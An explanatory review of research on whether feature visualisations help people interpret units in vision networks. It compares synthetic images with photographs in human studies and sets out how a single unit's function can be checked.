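The simple unit shows why adversarial training can help. If an attacker can change *s* and *t* by a total distance of 0.2, the activation *s* + 5*t* can fall by 0.2 × √26, or about 1.02, which is enough to cancel the whole response to a clear dog shape. A unit with the activation *s* + 0.5*t* loses at most 0.22, so adversarial training would favour it. At the same fixed total as before, its strongest image has an *s* of 0.89 and a *t* of 0.45. The image is now mostly shape, without any penalty on the fine pattern.

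Engstrom and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks are approximately invertible, so one can reconstruct something close to the original image from their activations. This agrees with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made model metamers easier for people to recognise.

Offert and Bell could reply that the researchers have only moved the constraint from the picture to the training, and Engstrom and colleagues do describe adversarial training as a way of imposing prior assumptions on features. But adversarial training changes what the network responds to, while a penalty on the picture leaves the network unchanged, so a readable image of an adversarially trained network can reflect the network itself. The same kind of network can have more or less readable features depending on its training, which supports the view that human and machine vision differ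 in degree. This does not make the readable images of ordinary networks any more trustworthy.

Some units may also be easier to read because they behave more simply. Geirhos and colleagues measured simplicity by how little the gradient's direction changed during the first steps of visualisation. Across 84 units, people tended to find those with smaller changes easier to interpret (correlation −0.36). Another measure of simplicity showed no significant relationship with interpretability, so the researchers treat the evidence as preliminary.

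A network that is stable against small changes to an image may not use the same features as people. *Robustness Beyond Security*, an article on adversarial training, points out that the features people use are stable in this way, but so are some features that we would not want a network to rely on. The grass behind a cow might be one example.

Geirhos and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found that visualisations and photographs activated its units to more similar degrees than in an ordinary network. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly stronger response than the visualisation. But their classifier still distinguished visualisations from photographs 99.2% of the time. The silent units also still made a whole layer's visualisations nearly identical, while the network's accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

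## What people learn about a network from its visualisations

To test whether visualisations help people understand a unit, researchers can ask people to predict how the unit will respond to new pictures. If the visualisations are informative, people who have seen them should predict better than those who have not. Researchers have run several such tests since 2020, usually comparing synthetic images with a much simpler aid, ordinary photographs that activate the same unit.

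### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates units in Inception-V1. For each unit, people saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or visualisations made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues.

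In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If people either know the answer or guess,

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

where *k* is the share of trials in which they know it. By this formula, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with visualisations and 84% with photographs. They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and felt surer of them.

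Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but it means that visualisations get no credit in the test for revealing something that rarely matters in photographs, such as sensitivity to a very fine pattern.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, people were right 72% of the time with visualisations and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating image (many publications present a unit this way), they were right about 64% of the time with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. By the formula above, people got the answer from a single visualisation in about 28% of trials.

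Experts on convolutional networks did no better than other people. The results were similar whether the researchers picked units that looked easy to interpret or chose them at random, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain them. People disagreed widely about how intuitive the visualisations were, and a few found them exhausting.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Visualisations might still be better than photographs at showing what causes a unit to respond. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with a dog's face, so it is hard to tell which one the unit responds to. A visualisation might show the eyes alone.

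Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this supposed advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and made two versions of each, both with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one version and least in the other. People had to choose the version that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the version in which the eyes are visible.

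Fifty people recruited online took the test with each kind of reference image. They were right 67% of the time with visualisations and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without reference images they were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible would be right 63% of the time.

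The visualisations therefore helped a little, but they gave no special insight into causes. The two lead researchers took the test too and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The square may sometimes have been a poor tool, since it can't neatly cover a feature that is long and thin or spread over the picture.

Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) asked people to match five sets of natural example images, to find the most that people could learn from visualisations. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

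### Larger networks and slightly harder photographs

Networks might become easier to understand as they grow. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things. Networks trained on more pictures also tend to make more human-like errors, which might mean they use features more familiar to people.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the same choice between two photographs. The nine networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to a newer convolutional network with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million pictures. Participants gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

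People who were given photographs as references were right about 80% of the time, whichever network they saw. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, which was almost ten years old. Networks that classified photographs more accurately, or whose decisions agreed better with people's, were no easier to interpret.

People did worse with visualisations of the more accurate networks. This may partly reflect the method used to make the visualisations, which researchers had tuned mostly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network but could not revisit every choice. People did significantly better with visualisations of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those of the ordinary one, as Engstrom and colleagues' work would suggest, but they still learned far more from photographs.

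Until then, people had chosen between the photographs that activated a unit most and least in the whole of ImageNet. The researchers made the test slightly harder for two networks by taking the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the top. People did much worse, and their scores with visualisations fell close to chance. So even in the easy test, a good score shows only that people can recognise a unit's most extreme responses, not that they know what the unit does with most photographs.

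### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, also found that people choosing between two photographs can pick the right one without any idea of what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating reference images show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, people can choose the other one.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. These give almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

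The baseline therefore differs between networks. In the earlier tests, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, which made the ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, the order reversed, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 23. But people could score at most 40 points above the baseline for the ResNet-50, and about 46 for the transformer. In both cases they gained a little under three-fifths of the possible points, so neither network is clearly easier to interpret.

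The same shortcut probably inflated the scores that Borowski and colleagues reported, since their participants also saw weakly activating images, and three participants said these were important. The shortcut cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs over visualisations, because that advantage also appeared when people saw one strongly activating image and no weak ones.

### Looking for features across units

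Another difficulty is that different objects share units, as Offert and Bell described. Networks seem to encode more features than they have units, so they have to represent some features with combinations of units. Visualising a single unit then gives a muddled picture, even if every feature is simple.

Colin and colleagues looked for the combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features from a large set. A transformer of the size called ViT-B describes each patch of a picture with a list of 768 numbers, *a*. The autoencoder approximates this list as

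*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*₇₆₈₀*d*₇₆₈₀

Each *d* is a fixed direction in the space of activations that represents one feature, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is present in the patch. There are ten times as many features as numbers in the original list, but at most 38 can be active for any one patch. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for a single thing, such as a dog's ear.

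These features are partly a product of the method. Sums of the features reproduced only 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, depending on the network. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, it recovered only 50% to 84% of the original features. But leaving out the unstable features changed a network's score on locating features by at most about 3 points.

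### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled pictures. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which researchers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks.

The researchers chose 559 photographs from different categories and picked the three features that mattered most for classifying each one. For every feature, people saw a synthetic visualisation made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. Because people saw all three together, the results show how well they understood features with the combined help, but cannot show how much the synthetic visualisation contributed.

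In the first task, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers compared the click with a heat map of that photograph. If *p* is the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and *m* is the share with lower values than the average, the score is

0.5 × *p* / *m* for a click below the average

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) for a click above it

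Suppose a feature is active only on a dog's ear, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activity. A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the others then scores 0.75. If the feature is spread more evenly and 50% of the pixels are below average, a click of the same rank scores 0.9. A click on a spot of average activity always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. Truly random clicks would average 0.35 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the scale does not favour concentrated features. But people who have learned nothing tend to click on the main object, which could raise their scores above 0.5.

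In the second task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the active regions of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions and pictures scored 0.19, and the best descriptions scored about 0.35. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. In all, they analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table gives the median for each network, with the locating score out of 100.

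| Network | Locating | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, did better than all of them on the first three measures. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a different kind of heat map, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, while its lead over SigLIP grew slightly to 16. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP have less legible features is therefore stronger than the evidence that foundation models in general do. The supervised networks may also have had an advantage, because the researchers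 chose features for their role in assigning labels to photographs, the task those networks were trained on.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a network's features. Of the six networks, they were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about them. People can each feel sure of what a feature means and still have different things in mind. Confidence was more informative in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, where people were both surer and more accurate with photographs, but it evidently can't be used to compare networks.

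### Capability and legibility

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's legibility and its ability to classify photographs, label the regions of a scene or tell which patches belong to the same object. They describe legibility as independent of capability, which is hard to establish with six networks. The correlation between the ability to label regions and the fit of descriptions was −0.77. This was not significant, but it would be a strong trade-off if it held for more networks. A safer conclusion is that the data give no evidence that networks automatically become more legible as they become more capable, which agrees with the 2023 results on scale.

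The more a network's features were confined to small regions, the better people located them (correlation 0.91) and described them (0.99). When a feature is active on a dog's ear, people can see what the highlighted regions have in common, but this is harder to see when a feature is active across half of a market stall. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's.

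Legibility also correlated with agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass, but not with agreement about fine visual differences, such as those between two butterflies. The researchers tested many such relationships on the same six networks, so some of the correlations could be due to chance, and networks with concentrated features may also tend to group things as people do. Even so, the large differences between networks of similar design suggest that training affects how foreign their features look to us.

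### Deserts in the sunglasses

Offert and Bell give two examples of what can happen when people interpret a visualisation without testing their interpretation. They visualised the output units of InceptionV3 and picked out some surprising images. The image for "sunglasses" mixed glasses with parts of bodies, and the lenses seemed to reflect landscapes, which Offert and Bell took for deserts.

Offert and Bell then looked at the training photographs. Many were close-ups of sunglasses with the surroundings or the photographer reflected in the lenses, so the network had learned from pictures with reflections. But the photographs did not support their more specific reading of the reflections as deserts. They could not have told from the image alone which part of their reading was right. They conclude that viewers add context of their own when they interpret such images.

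The image for "fence" seemed to show people confined behind fences. The training photographs partly supported this reading, since a few of the 1,300 showed such scenes. The visualisation drew attention to a pattern that someone listing the objects in the collection might have missed.

Offert and Bell go further and say that people behind fences will raise the network's score for "fence". A search through the training photographs can't establish this, because a network need not use everything in them. To test it, one would have to remove the people from such pictures, leaving the fence, and see whether the score drops.

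### Checking one unit

Supporters of feature visualisation can accept much of this criticism, because they treat an image as a hypothesis to test. Olah and his co-authors had already used photographs to correct their first impression of a unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads. In 2020, Olah and other researchers began studying circuits, groups of connected units that together compute something. Borowski and colleagues describe the approach as that of a natural science, in which researchers study one network at length and keep a claim until evidence refutes it.

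Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) followed this approach in *Curve Detectors*. The visualisation of one unit they studied in Inception-V1 shows a curve, which suggests that the unit detects curves in a particular orientation. But the image alone cannot rule out that the unit responds to any edge, to round objects such as wheels, or to a texture made up of small arcs.

The next step is to examine how the unit responds to natural photographs. Looking only at those that activate it most isn't enough, since a unit could respond strongly to curves and moderately to something unrelated, such as fur. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sorted photographs by content and compared how strongly each group activated the unit. The photographs that activated it weakly contained features such as straight edges and angles, which resemble parts of curves. The researchers concluded that the unit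 had no unrelated second function.

Photographs of curves differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also drew curves and changed one property at a time. The curve detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and texture made little difference. This rules out the idea that a unit responds only to one kind of round object, such as wheels, because a thin drawn arc should then hardly activate it.

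The last step is to find out how the unit produces its response. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used a network's weights to work out how it detects curves, then applied the main ideas of that method to build a small network by hand. Its units responded much like the original network's curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations. This result would be unlikely if the weights had been misread, though different mechanisms can produce similar responses.

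Cammarata and colleagues also treat the visualisation as evidence that curves cause the unit to activate, since searching for an image that activates it produces a curve. This evidence is not enough by itself, because Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that their visualisations were unrelated to their responses to photographs. The tests with photographs and drawn curves would have revealed such an alteration, because the unit would not have responded to the curves.

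Curve detectors are relatively easy to test because researchers can draw curves with known radii and orientations. They can't draw dogs that differ only in how doglike they are, so to test a dog detector they have to edit photographs, and each edit may change more than they intended.

The same steps work for other units, provided that each claim rests on the right kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
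|---|---|
| A pattern can activate the unit strongly | The visualisation and the activation it produces |
| The unit responds to that pattern in photographs | Photographs from the whole range of activations, including weak ones |
| The pattern itself matters, rather than something that usually comes with it | Drawn or edited pictures that change one property at a time |
| The network uses the unit to reach its answer | A change in the answer when someone switches the unit off |
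| The training photographs contain the pattern | A count of the photographs that show it |

People are less likely to misread a unit's visualisations if they look at several images rather than one, as Borowski and colleagues' results show. It also helps to write down what they see before looking at the training photographs, because it is easy to find support for a reading afterwards. Others should describe the images independently, since a person's confidence in a reading is a poor check on whether it is right. Studies that measure how much visualisations help should include people who see none, because those people may already do better than chance.

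### What a still image leaves out

These checks suit units that respond once to a still picture. In a recurrent network, a unit can respond to the same picture differently at each step, so a researcher has to choose a step and search for the image that most activates the unit at that step. Byra and colleagues found units whose preferred patterns changed between early and late steps. A single image of such a unit would misrepresent it at other steps. A series of images, one per step, would show that the response changes but not how one step leads to the next.

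Suppose one unit's activation rises with the number of oranges on a market stall, and another's rises with the total area of orange colour. Both units' visualisations would probably be full of oranges. Two controlled pictures can tell the units apart, because 16 small oranges cover the same area as 4 oranges of twice the diameter. If a unit's activation is higher for the 16 small oranges, it is sensitive to number.

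A network that reports how many oranges are in an image might count them one after another or estimate their number all at once. To find out which, a researcher could clear the stored count after 8 of 16 oranges. A network that counts in sequence should then count only the remaining 8 and answer 8, while one that estimates has no running count to clear. Visualising the final unit couldn't replace this experiment, because it would produce the same kind of image for both networks.

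Visualisations are also harder to interpret when a network chooses where to look, because its choice can depend on its memory of what it has already seen as well as on the picture. A dark shape at the lower left of the market photograph may attract the network's next glimpse if it has not yet examined that region, but not if it has just identified the dog there. An image of what attracts the network's gaze would show the shape but not this dependence on memory.

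The relevant step may also be spread across several units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on simple laboratory tasks. Two of the tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one kind of network, switching off the units that seemed to specialise in one task did not selectively impair that task, and an index of how selective the damage was stayed at 0. When they removed combinations of units instead, each set of combinations mainly affected one of the two tasks, and the index rose to 0.47.

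Someone who visualised that network's units one at a time would have missed this division of labour. Saha and colleagues found it by removing the combinations while the network was running. They removed them at every time step, so their result shows that a task depends on a combination but not when. To find out when, they would have to remove the combination at one time step at a time and see which removals lead to wrong answers.
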